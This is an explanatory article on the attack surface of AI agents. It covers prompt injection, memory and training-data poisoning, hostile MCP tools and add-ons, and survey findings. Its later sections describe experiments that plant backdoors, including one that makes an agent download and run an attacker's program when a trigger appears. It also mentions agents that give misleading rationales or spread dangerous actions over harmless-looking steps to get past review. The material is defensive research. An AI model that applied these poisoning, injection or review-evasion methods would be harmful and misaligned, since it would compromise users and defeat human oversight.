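# The attack surface of AI agents: poisoned training data, manipulated security tools and compromised code

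## What an AI agent is and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In an agent, that text describes a job and the available actions, and the model's continuation names the next action. The program carries out the action with a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and sort through security alerts. Most of this work requires the agent to read text written by strangers, and much of it requires someone else's passwords or access keys.

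An attacker can exploit an agent without breaking into the machine it runs on. It may be enough to influence what the model learned, or what the agent reads or installs while working. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it or take something from it. An agent has the attack surface of ordinary software, including faulty logins and memory errors, and the model adds to it.

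### The loop and its parts

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Engineers also call this software a harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* compares the model to an engine and includes the prompts, the tools and the record of what has happened so far in the harness. This division matters for security because a model on its own can only produce text. When an agent deletes a file or sends an email, the harness performs the action in response to the model's output.

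*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent writes, runs and installs code on a developer's machine or in an automated system. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools and their descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may change, any standing instructions from the user, and finally the user's request. The model responds with either a finished reply or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

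The prompt therefore keeps growing, and a hostile sentence that enters it in the third round is still there in the thirtieth. Codex replaces a very long conversation with a shorter version because a model can take in only so much text at once, but the hostile sentence or its effect may survive.

Each item in the prompt also has a rank. Instructions from the system outrank those from the developer, which outrank those from the user, and text from a web page could rank below them all. This ranking does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in that text, because generative models take instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The model has learned to follow the ranking, but no mechanism outside the model enforces it.

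Many agents also have a memory, notes they keep between sessions, and nearly all useful ones have credentials. These are secret keys or tokens that prove an agent's identity to other services, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign partner agencies. Attackers can steal keys that an organisation shares among several agents or never changes. An attacker who controls an agent's behaviour doesn't need to steal its keys, because the agent will use them on the attacker's behalf. The agencies' main remedy is least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task needs. A calendar assistant that serves one person but can read everyone's meetings breaks this rule.

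### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source program. Before the agent reads the request, it reads standing instructions. According to course slides from UT Austin, these are stored in the user's own settings and in instruction files inside the repository, the shared folder that holds the project's code. Anyone with permission to change the repository may have written those files.

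The agent opens the bug report, which any stranger may have written if the project is public. It then searches for the files that the report mentions and reads them, including the comments, so it now relies on everyone who has contributed to that code.

The fix needs an extra software package, which the agent downloads from a public registry. The agent relies on the package's authors both when it reads their documentation and when it runs their code. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, counts planted instructions and hostile code as different attacks even when they arrive in the same package. A planted instruction works only if the model follows it, while hostile code works whenever it runs. In an example of a planted instruction from *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a user asks an assistant to set up a popular project, and the assistant downloads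 and runs a program because a line on the project's front page tells AI tools to do so. A more sceptical model would help against planted instructions, but not against hostile code inside a package that the user wanted.

Either route makes this a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software, data or services they already trust. Another example from Dehghantanha is a calculator add-on that does arithmetic until a particular prompt arrives, then acts with the agent's permissions.

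Next the agent edits the code. What the model writes depends on the people who wrote its training data and on whoever supplied the model. Their influence is easy to overlook because no outsider is visible at this step.

When the agent runs the tests, it also runs the new package, both under its own permissions. The output goes back into the prompt, as does the reply of any outside service the user has connected. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, who connects a security scanner without knowing that an attacker runs it. The scanner returns genuine warnings for a while, then returns an instruction to read a secret file and send the contents to a web address. Gemini CLI flagged a crude version of the instruction as suspicious and ignored it, and the researchers built their system to search for versions that work. Restricting the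 agent's access may not prevent this attack either. According to Bolin, Codex limits the files and network that its own command line can reach, but leaves tools from outside servers to enforce their own limits.

Finally, the agent uses the developer's token to submit the change. An automated build pipeline (also called CI/CD) then typically runs the project's tests, packages the result and publishes it to a registry. Other developers and agents install that package, which puts them in the same position as the first agent when it downloaded its package.

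A similar problem affects agents in a security operations centre, the team and systems that monitor an organisation's logs and alerts and respond to attacks. If an employee's account logs in from two continents within an hour, the centre's software raises an alert and an analyst decides whether to lock the account. An agent that reads the logs for the analyst also reads text that attackers chose, such as the username they typed in a failed login.

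### Injection and poisoning

Prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads that the model then treats as an instruction. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The injection is direct when the user types the hostile text, and indirect when a third party plants it in something the model will read. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions, in which case the victim is often the user.

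Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, some public training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there.

Attackers often use poisoning to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a certain text or situation, called the trigger. The payload is the harmful output or action the attacker wants. For example, a model might write sound login pages but leave out the password check whenever a file mentions one particular company. The company's name is the trigger and the missing check is the payload. A good trigger is rare in normal use, according to NIST's glossary, since a common one would give the backdoor away. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, by making a model recommend insecure code to all its users.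 Injections have payloads too, such as the forwarded messages in the email example.

NIST distinguishes injection from poisoning by what the attacker controls. In an injection, the attacker controls resources the model consumes while it works, and in poisoning, part of the training data it learned from. A practical test is to restart the same model with an empty memory and clean files, which removes an injection but not poisoning. If someone kept a record of what the agent read, it will contain the injected text, which a defender can delete. After poisoning, the record may show only a harmless-looking trigger, and the defender has to retrain or replace the model.

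The term "memory poisoning" is misleading because the attack leaves the model unchanged. An attacker plants false or hostile entries in the store that an agent keeps between sessions, and they take effect when the agent reads them. "Poisoned" document collections that a model searches for answers work the same way. Like training-data poisoning, both attacks last. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an injection affects only one session unless the system has memory, which lets it persist.

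### The points of attack in order of time

The table follows an agent from the making of its model to the use of its output.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishes or alters text that a developer later collects | As long as anyone uses the model |
| Model files | Offers a doctored model for download | As long as anyone uses the model |
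| Add-ons | Publishes a hostile add-on or takes over a trusted one | Until someone removes it |
| Material read at work | Plants text in a web page, email or bug report | Usually one session |
| Memory | Gets a false entry into the agent's store | Until someone finds and deletes it |
| Tools | Writes a misleading description or returns hostile results | While the tool stays connected |
| Code that comes out | Lets others install what the agent wrote | Until users replace the software |

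Training has two phases, and an attacker might reach either. Pretraining comes first and uses a vast body of text, much of it from the open web. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or agent, and NIST notes that it too may draw on contributions from large numbers of people.

A doctored model file can be dangerous in two unrelated ways: some file formats allow code to run on the computer that opens the file, and the model itself may have learned to misbehave. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a safer format removes only the first danger. Further training by the new owner may not remove the second, since researchers have found backdoors that survive it.

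Add-ons and tools overlap. A skill or plugin is an add-on of instructions, code or both that an agent loads to gain an ability. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside services. Under MCP, a tool's description is ordinary prose that often goes straight into the prompt, so it can influence the model before the agent uses the tool. A server can also change its list of tools during a session, so an earlier approval may not cover the tools the agent sees later.

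Some attacks take effect immediately, while others lie dormant. Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, which a hostile skill can illustrate. The attacker puts the skill on a marketplace (insertion). An agent finds and loads it (exposure), and the model accepts its text as guidance (interpretation). When a suitable task comes along, the agent runs a harmful command (activation). The skill stays installed and may spread to other agents (persistence) until somebody notices, removes it and cancels any stolen keys (recovery). Weeks can pass between insertion and activation, so the log from the day of the damage may not contain the cause. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by timescale: within one call to the model, within a session, across sessions through memory, or in the model itself.

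### Target, carrier and instrument

AI can play three roles in an attack. It is the target when the attacker wants to corrupt or control the AI system itself, for example by poisoning a model or using an injection to make an email assistant act against its user.

An AI agent is an unwitting carrier when it passes harm on to others. NIST describes an email that instructs the assistant reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, so that the message spreads like a computer worm. A coding agent that adds a hostile package to a project is also a carrier, even if nobody targeted that agent.

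In the third role, the AI is the attacker's instrument. The attacker is the user and asks the AI to write fraudulent emails or malicious programs. Because the instructions come from the user rather than a third party who injected them, protection against injection does not help. Defense depends on whether the model refuses and whether its provider notices the misuse. NIST's request for information excludes this kind of misuse, and Chu assigns malware writing and automated phishing to a separate literature.

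A single incident can involve all three roles. An attacker might use one model to write a bug report that hijacks a coding agent, which then submits code that harms the project's users.

### Kinds of evidence

A threat model is an analysis of who might attack a system, how, and why. It can show that a route of attack exists, but not how often attackers use it.

In training experiments, researchers poison a model and compare it with a clean one. This gives strong evidence of cause and effect, but it assumes that the poison gets into the training data. Researchers test that assumption by measuring how much text an attacker could place, or has placed, on web pages used for training data. Finding such text does not prove that any model learned from it.

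Competitions and benchmarks test attacks on running agents and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's aim is met. Studies may count ten tries at one task as ten attempts or as one, and the second method gives a higher rate when some tries fail and at least one succeeds. Zhang and colleagues, who collected such rates in their review of generative AI threats, warn against comparing them across categories of attack. NIST cautions that the rates can also be too low, because a real attacker may have more time, money or luck than the testers. Chu, surveying 116 papers up to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or sit in the model itself, so a low rate does not show that an agent can resist them.

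Field samples are hostile packages, files and web pages that investigators collect in the wild. They prove that attackers are trying, but a sample alone does not show that an attack on any agent succeeded. Incident reports document attacks that harmed victims. They come from organisations that noticed an attack and chose to publish, often with an interest in how it is portrayed, so readers cannot use them to work out how common such attacks are.

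Evidence about defences is thinner. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source links a safeguard to a particular attack, but someone had directly tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them.

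## Threat models: why autonomy widens exposure

When a chatbot follows a planted instruction, it produces a bad answer, and someone still has to act on it. An agent that follows the same instruction may have sent the file before its owner looks at the screen. The argument that autonomy widens exposure has five premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel.
2. The agent holds its owner's permissions.
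3. It acts before anyone checks.
4. It keeps state between sessions.
5. It reads far more untrusted material than a person would.

If all five hold, a stranger who can get an agent to read their text can often do things that only the owner should be able to do. Australian guidance for security managers, ASD (2026), attributes new attack paths to much the same features: excessive system access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards.

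### Which premises a designer can remove

The shared channel is the hardest to remove, because it comes from the way language models work. Chu calls the resulting fault "principal trust inversion": material from the environment should have the least authority over an agent, yet the agent gives considerable authority to the results of its tools. Chu states that this fault explains every documented attack on an agent's use of tools, though the survey also uses the phrase "nearly all". The weaker claim is correct, because the survey's tool-use category also includes agents that break into other people's software without anyone having tricked them.

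Designers can feed instructions and outside data to the model through separate inputs. Chu reports that one such technique, StruQ, substantially reduced successful injections in controlled evaluations. Designers can also split the agent into separate roles. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the part that reads a stranger's email has no tools and the part with tools never sees the email. How well this works depends on what the reader passes to the actuator. A reader that returns only a date and an amount can still pass on a false amount, but one that returns a free-text summary can also pass on the attacker's instruction.

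Permissions are much easier to cut. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with credentials that expire when the job ends. But the job may need a dangerous combination of permissions. Chu defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a series of permitted tool calls whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to allow. For example, an assistant may need to read customer records and send email, and a system that checks each call separately would approve both the read and the email that leaks the records.

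An agent does not have to act unchecked. The agencies want a person to approve actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, and they want designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Requiring approval for every step would keep the agent from acting unchecked, but it would also remove most of the reason for having one. If a person reviews only a few steps, they depend on the agent's own account of them. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an agent can give a misleading rationale or spread a dangerous action over several harmless-looking steps, and Chu adds that the quality of review falls as the volume rises.

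A designer can also switch memory off. Chu illustrates the risk of leaving it on with an invented customer-support agent. The agent receives a receipt in which tiny text tells it to remember that one customer's refunds above $500 need no verification. Six weeks later, it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs of the two sessions show a routine ticket and a routine refund. This delay is typical of the published attacks. In Truong-Le and colleagues' review, 31 of 34 attacks on memory and document stores take effect when the agent later retrieves the planted text.

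Clearing an agent's memory may not remove a compromise, because files, add-ons and settings also persist. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that deleting a hostile email leaves behind any memory entry it created, and that replacing the model leaves a malicious skill in place.

Whether an agent reads more hostile text than a person depends on its job. An agent that matches a company's own invoices may well read less of it than a clerk who receives many phishing emails. A research agent that opens 200 web pages in a few minutes reads more than a person would, and it may also read text that a person never sees, such as comments in a page's code. Restricting the agent to a list of approved sources removes much of this exposure but makes it less useful for open-ended searches.

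Not all of the premises are necessary for harm. An injection cannot take effect without the shared channel or do harm without some permission, while memory and volume only make the harm more lasting or more likely. An agent without memory can still leak a file, but only if it can reach the file. Matsuoka likewise argues that hidden malicious behaviour may be inert in a model that has no authority, while a clean model with too many privileges can cause substantial harm even if it is only modestly susceptible to attack.

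### The confused deputy

Combining borrowed permissions with outside requests is an old problem in computer security. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

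Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It served both the computer's operator and the user, and it could not specify to the operating system whose authority it was using to open a file. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant permission to use it. If the program had required a capability instead of a file name, this user would not have had one for the billing file.

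The agencies apply the term to a hypothetical purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. In another of their scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. Hardy's remedy would prevent this because the agent would need the employee's own permission to delete the logs, which the employee doesn't have.

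Prompt injection fits the pattern less well. The user of an email assistant is allowed to forward their own mail, so when a stranger's message tells the assistant to forward it, the assistant acts with the user's valid permission. A permission check can confirm that the user may forward mail, but not that the user wanted this message forwarded. A designer can get closer to enforcing what the user wanted by tying permissions to the task, so that an assistant asked to summarise the inbox cannot send anything. This works when the designer knows in advance what a task will require, but people often want agents for tasks whose requirements nobody can specify beforehand.

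Hardy's compiler also had a specific flaw that programmers could find and correct, whereas an agent's confusion can depend on the wording of whatever it reads. And if a model has a backdoor from its training, the hostile behaviour is already part of the model and does not result from confusion about whose request it is serving.

### Repeated exposure

The more untrusted items an agent reads, the more likely it is to be hijacked at least once, even if the risk from each item is small. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each item has an independent 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent. The chance that the agent reads 200 items without being hijacked is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one hijack is about 63%. For 20 items it is just under 10%, and for 1,000 items it is above 99%.

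The 0.5% is the chance that an item is hostile multiplied by the chance that a hostile item succeeds. For example, one item in 20 might be hostile, and one hostile item in ten might succeed. Halving either probability, or the number of items, lowers the 63% to about 39%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since the same text sent to the same model will tend to keep succeeding or keep failing. Suppose 10% of agents have a weakness that gives each item a 5% chance of success, and the other 90% resist everything. The average is still 0.5% per item, but the chance that a given agent is compromised within 200 items is only about 10%. In the extreme case, where all 200 attempts succeed or fail together, that chance is 0.5%.

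Correlation concentrates the damage without reducing it, because the average number of successful attacks is one per 200 items in all these cases. A company that runs a thousand copies of one agent may see nothing for months and then lose control of all of them to one message. Matsuoka lists this correlated exposure among the reasons a compromise of agents could be unusually damaging. If an attacker can see failures and rewrite the text, the calculation can underestimate the chance of a successful attack, because each attempt may be more likely to work than the last.

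Agents that send messages can pass an attack on. Suppose each hijacked agent hijacks, on average, 0.5 agents of its own type and 0.6 of another type, and the other type does the same. The attack would die out within either type alone, but with both types present each hijack leads to 1.1 more, so the attack spreads. Matsuoka works through a similar case with a growth factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 when the operator isolates agents from outside contact and limits what persists. These inputs are also assumptions. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went all the way from a dormant implant to destruction across many agents.

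### Seven layers and four timescales

Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model, from April 2026, divides an agent system into seven layers according to what each accepts without verification. Chu then placed the survey's 116 papers in the model, some in more than one place, for a total of 144 placements.

| Layer | What it takes on trust | Example of a problem | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The model's training | A backdoor | 32 |
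| Cognitive | The model's own reasoning | A false premise that changes the plan | 22 |
| Memory | Retrieved notes and documents | A planted memory entry | 25 |
| Tool execution | The results of tools | An injection in a web page | 27 |
| Coordination | Messages from other agents | A hijacked agent that passes on instructions | 15 |
| Ecosystem | Installed add-ons and packages | A hostile MCP server | 12 |
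| Governance | Logs as a faithful record | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause | 11 |

The four timescales (one call to the model, one session, several sessions, or the model itself) describe the time between planting an attack and the harm it causes. The last timescale also covers gradual drift in an agent's behaviour, which can occur without an attacker.

Seven layers and four timescales make a grid of 28 cells. Attacks that take effect within one session account for 105 of the 144 placements. Only nine placements (6.3%) fall in the six cells that combine the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with the two slowest timescales. Chu argues that these neglected cells contain the most severe threats. The grid supports the claim of neglect, but it counts papers rather than measuring harm, so it cannot support the claim about severity.

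The counts depend on one person's coding decisions. Chu varied the coding in several ways and the share stayed below 9%, although such tests would not reveal a consistent bias. Some entries are puzzling. The survey discusses doctored model files under the ecosystem layer, yet that layer has no papers on the slowest timescale. Chu also reports that seven cells have no defence and that three of them contain documented attacks, but one of the other four has six papers in the survey's grid, some on backdoor attacks.

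Chu's boldest claim is that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The reasoning is short. Take a control that looks only at data from its own layer. If an attack leaves that data unchanged, the control receives the same input whether or not there is an attack, so it raises the alarm equally often:

Pr[alert | attack] = Pr[alert | no attack]

Suppose someone has trained a backdoor into a model so that it deletes a project's files when a trigger appears. The backdoor is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it belongs to the foundation layer. When the trigger appears, the model issues the delete command, but a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can do, blocks it because the project folder is read-only. The sandbox works at the tool layer and prevents the deletion without access to the weights.

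The survey's main text gets this case wrong. It states that a control will neither detect nor block an attack that introduces its hostile content only at another layer, as the backdoor does. The theorem in the appendix adds the condition that the attack must leave the data at every other layer unchanged. It covers only alerts, not blocking, and excludes effects that the agent itself carries between layers. This version is true, but it applies to the backdoor only until the model acts. An attack that does its harm through a command changes the commands, and a control can then inspect them.

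The claim does hold for some backdoors. Chu describes a financial adviser agent whose backdoor slants its recommendations towards particular securities. No recommendation is glaringly wrong and the agent runs no forbidden command, so a sandbox has nothing to block. A sandbox also can't find a backdoor in advance or remove it. But for dormant backdoors, Chu recommends only checking the model's origin, auditing later training, inspecting the weights and long-term monitoring, and leaves out sandboxing. Matsuoka counts independent control over what an agent can do among the most reliable protections, which is better advice when the harm is an action the agent takes.

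### The surveys and the official guidance

Another 2026 survey, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues), reviews 66 studies and separates the threats that researchers have tested from those they have only listed.

| Survey | Material | How it sorts attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chu | 116 papers | By layer and timescale |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 98 sources, 284 attacks | By cause, in eight classes |
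| Dehghantanha | Research and industry reports from 2023 to 2025 | By the attacker's goal, entry point and path |
| Baek and colleagues | 66 studies, including 22 with tested attacks and public materials | By part affected, boundary crossed, security property violated and type of agent tested |

Researchers can put the same attack in very different categories. Truong-Le and colleagues classify a hostile instruction in an MCP tool's description as a tool attack, while Chu classifies it as an ecosystem attack. We therefore learn little about real attacks from a claim that one category is the largest. Even within Truong-Le and colleagues' review, tool attacks are the largest class by number of attacks (70 of 284), but prompt injection appears in the most sources (38 of 98).

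The number of attacks is a matter of judgement. Two people independently coded the sources for that review. Of the 367 attacks that at least one of them recorded, only 164 were on both lists. They agreed on the class of 79% of the 159 attacks they could compare. They settled their differences afterwards, but another pair might have reached a very different total from 284.

The surveys agree about where evidence is thin. Baek and colleagues found that tested attacks mostly target prompts, reasoning, memory and tools, usually in single agents. Fewer tests cover persistent attacks or groups of agents. Chu's grid is sparse in a similar area, although both surveys draw on the same young literature. Recovery gets even less attention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues recorded, 247 aim to prevent attacks and two concern recovery. They rated the protection as strong in only 32 of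 the 278 cases with a direct test.

The main official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April 2026, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) did so on 1 May. The guidance groups risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Some of these risks don't require an attacker. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

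Besides calling for more layers of defence, the agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their opening observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also list more than a hundred recommended practices without ranking them, and illustrate the risks with hypothetical scenarios. They concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The advice is sensible, but it rests more on general security experience than on measurements of agents. For cyber defence agents, an Australian notice of 24 July 2026 (ASD, 2026) suggests live monitoring, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent.

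The best-known industry lists are ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques from the research organisation MITRE, and the rankings published by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP). The agencies recommend both for threat modelling but warn that they focus on weaknesses of language models and may miss some that are unique to agents. Chu objects that OWASP's labels are too broad to help a designer choose a defence. Chu puts two known cases under the label "insecure plugin design": an email add-on that secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker, and a flaw that let files in a project make GitHub Copilot run commands. Checking the add-on before loading it would address the first, but the second needs a sandbox.

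### The case that little of this is new

A sceptic can reply that the techniques are old and that ordinary access control defends against most of them. Hostile packages existed long before agents, and Hardy's paper is almost forty years old. The agencies come close to this view, since they describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to protect them within existing security frameworks.

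Some evidence supports the sceptic. An organisation that fixed only familiar software bugs would still remove many vulnerabilities. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution in 11 agent frameworks. Chu cites Hou and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of open-source MCP servers and found that 43% were vulnerable to command injection, a familiar bug in which outside input runs as a command, while 5% had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions.

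Access control also works regardless of why the model misbehaved. A read-only folder protects its files from an injection, a backdoor or an honest mistake. But setting the limits is harder with agents. The agencies note that a permission checked only at start-up can be out of date by the time an agent uses it, and that rules designed for human staff do not always suit agents.

Access control has a more serious limit: it restricts which actions an agent can take, but some agents can do harm with the action they exist to perform. An agent that closes false alarms in a security operations centre must have permission to close alarms. If an attacker's text in a log causes the agent to classify a real intrusion as a false alarm, it closes the alarm without exceeding its permissions. Removing that permission would prevent the agent from doing its job, so the protection has to come from the model's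 resistance to hostile text or from a person who checks the decision.

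## Training experiments: can poisoned data plant a backdoor in an agent?

An agent's resistance to hostile text is little use if it has already learned hostile behaviour in training. Researchers have tested whether an outsider could teach an agent such behaviour by poisoning its training data. They assumed that the poisoned examples would reach the training data, and they used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

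### How a document plants a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position in a document, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. If several hundred documents contain an odd string followed by gibberish, training on each one makes the model slightly more likely to produce gibberish after that string.

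It may seem that billions of clean documents should drown out a few hundred poisoned ones. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training tries to minimise

L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and each L measures how badly the model predicts that part of the data. A small ε makes the second term small. But if the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, the model can reduce the second term without increasing the first, because no clean document shows anything else following the trigger. A common phrase makes a poor trigger for the same reason, since clean documents would contradict the poison.

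Post-training then changes the weights again, using examples of good behaviour that don't contain the trigger. A developer who knew the trigger could add examples of the model behaving well when it is present, but the attacker keeps it secret. The link between the trigger and the bad behaviour can still fade, because the weights that store it are also used for other tasks and change as the model learns new things. Experiments are needed to measure how much it fades.

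### Early experiments

The first targets were programs that suggest the next piece of code. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues taught two such programs to recommend a weak encryption mode whenever a programmer was setting up encryption. Their poisoned files contained the insecure code openly, so an ordinary code scanner could find and remove them. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) got around the scanners by moving the insecure code into comments, which scanners usually ignore but models learn from.

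They then left the most suspicious word out of the poison. They made several copies of each poisoned file and, in each copy, put a different random word both in an earlier line and in the insecure code. This taught the model to copy whatever word appeared in the earlier line. In real projects, that line usually contains the word the attacker needs, so the model copies it and completes the insecure code.

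Researchers poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset). The model had 350 million parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, including its weights. When the poison was in comments, at least one of ten suggestions was insecure for about 41% of relevant prompts. When the word was missing from the poisoned data, the figure was 20%, rising to 39% when the researchers drew 50 suggestions per prompt. The attack also requires a programmer to accept the insecure suggestion.

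*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year, and the models still did so after safety training. The researchers had inserted the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubted that a real attacker would have that kind of access, and instead tested poisoning during pretraining, when the data comes from the open web.

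In one experiment, researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models on clean data. Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect. One trigger made the model produce gibberish, and another made it repeat its private instructions. The third attack had no trigger and shifted the model's opinions about products and facts. The fourth, which was the closest to what *Sleeper Agents* had warned about, was meant to make the model obey harmful requests. It failed, though the trigger did make the 7-billion-parameter model's replies incoherent. The gibberish attack was much easier to plant and survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

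### 250 documents and a gibberish payload

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data means poisoning one billion tokens for every trillion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples when the model and its training data are larger.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

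A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages, let the model continue them, and scored the results by perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is, so gibberish scores high. Even an increase of 50 means a visible loss of quality.

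The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when it used 250 poisoned documents, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest one's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

The timing of the gibberish during training points to the same conclusion. With 500 poisoned documents in the data, it began between about a quarter and a little over half of the way through training. With 250, it began later, mostly after the halfway point. In both cases the models had by then been trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, which also explains why 100 were not enough.

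The researchers chose gibberish, about the easiest payload, because they could measure it in a model that had only been through pretraining. They did not test whether this backdoor survives realistic post-training. A second backdoor, which switched a model from English to German, weakened slowly during further pretraining on clean data, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code.

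### A backdoor that runs a command

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a payload that would matter in an agent, a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the program at any time, so a fixed command gives them continuing control over what runs on the victim's machine.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the Qwen3 design. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was poisoned. They assumed an attacker who can publish text but knows nothing about the rest of the training.

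Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training, which turned it into an agent that issues command-line instructions. First, it imitated about 140,000 examples, including many command-line tasks. Next, it learned from pairs of answers to favour the safer one. Finally, it repeatedly attempted 200 command-line tasks and received a reward when a program confirmed that its answer was right.

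The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is a fake conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. A declaration states the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, for example in a forum answer, a manual page or a routine repair note saying that a certain step now runs the command. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the documents on thousands of technical topics so that the rule appeared in many settings.

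They also compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks that does not appear in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to plant it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker does not need to plant anything once the model is in use.

The table gives the results for declarations at 0.1% poison after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

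| Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Post-training did little to weaken the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor trigger more often. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file path triggered it on 30% of prompts after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format, and on 92% after the first stage of post-training. The two later stages barely changed this rate. Paths absent from the poisoned documents triggered the backdoor just as often as paths the model had seen, so it had learned the general pattern.

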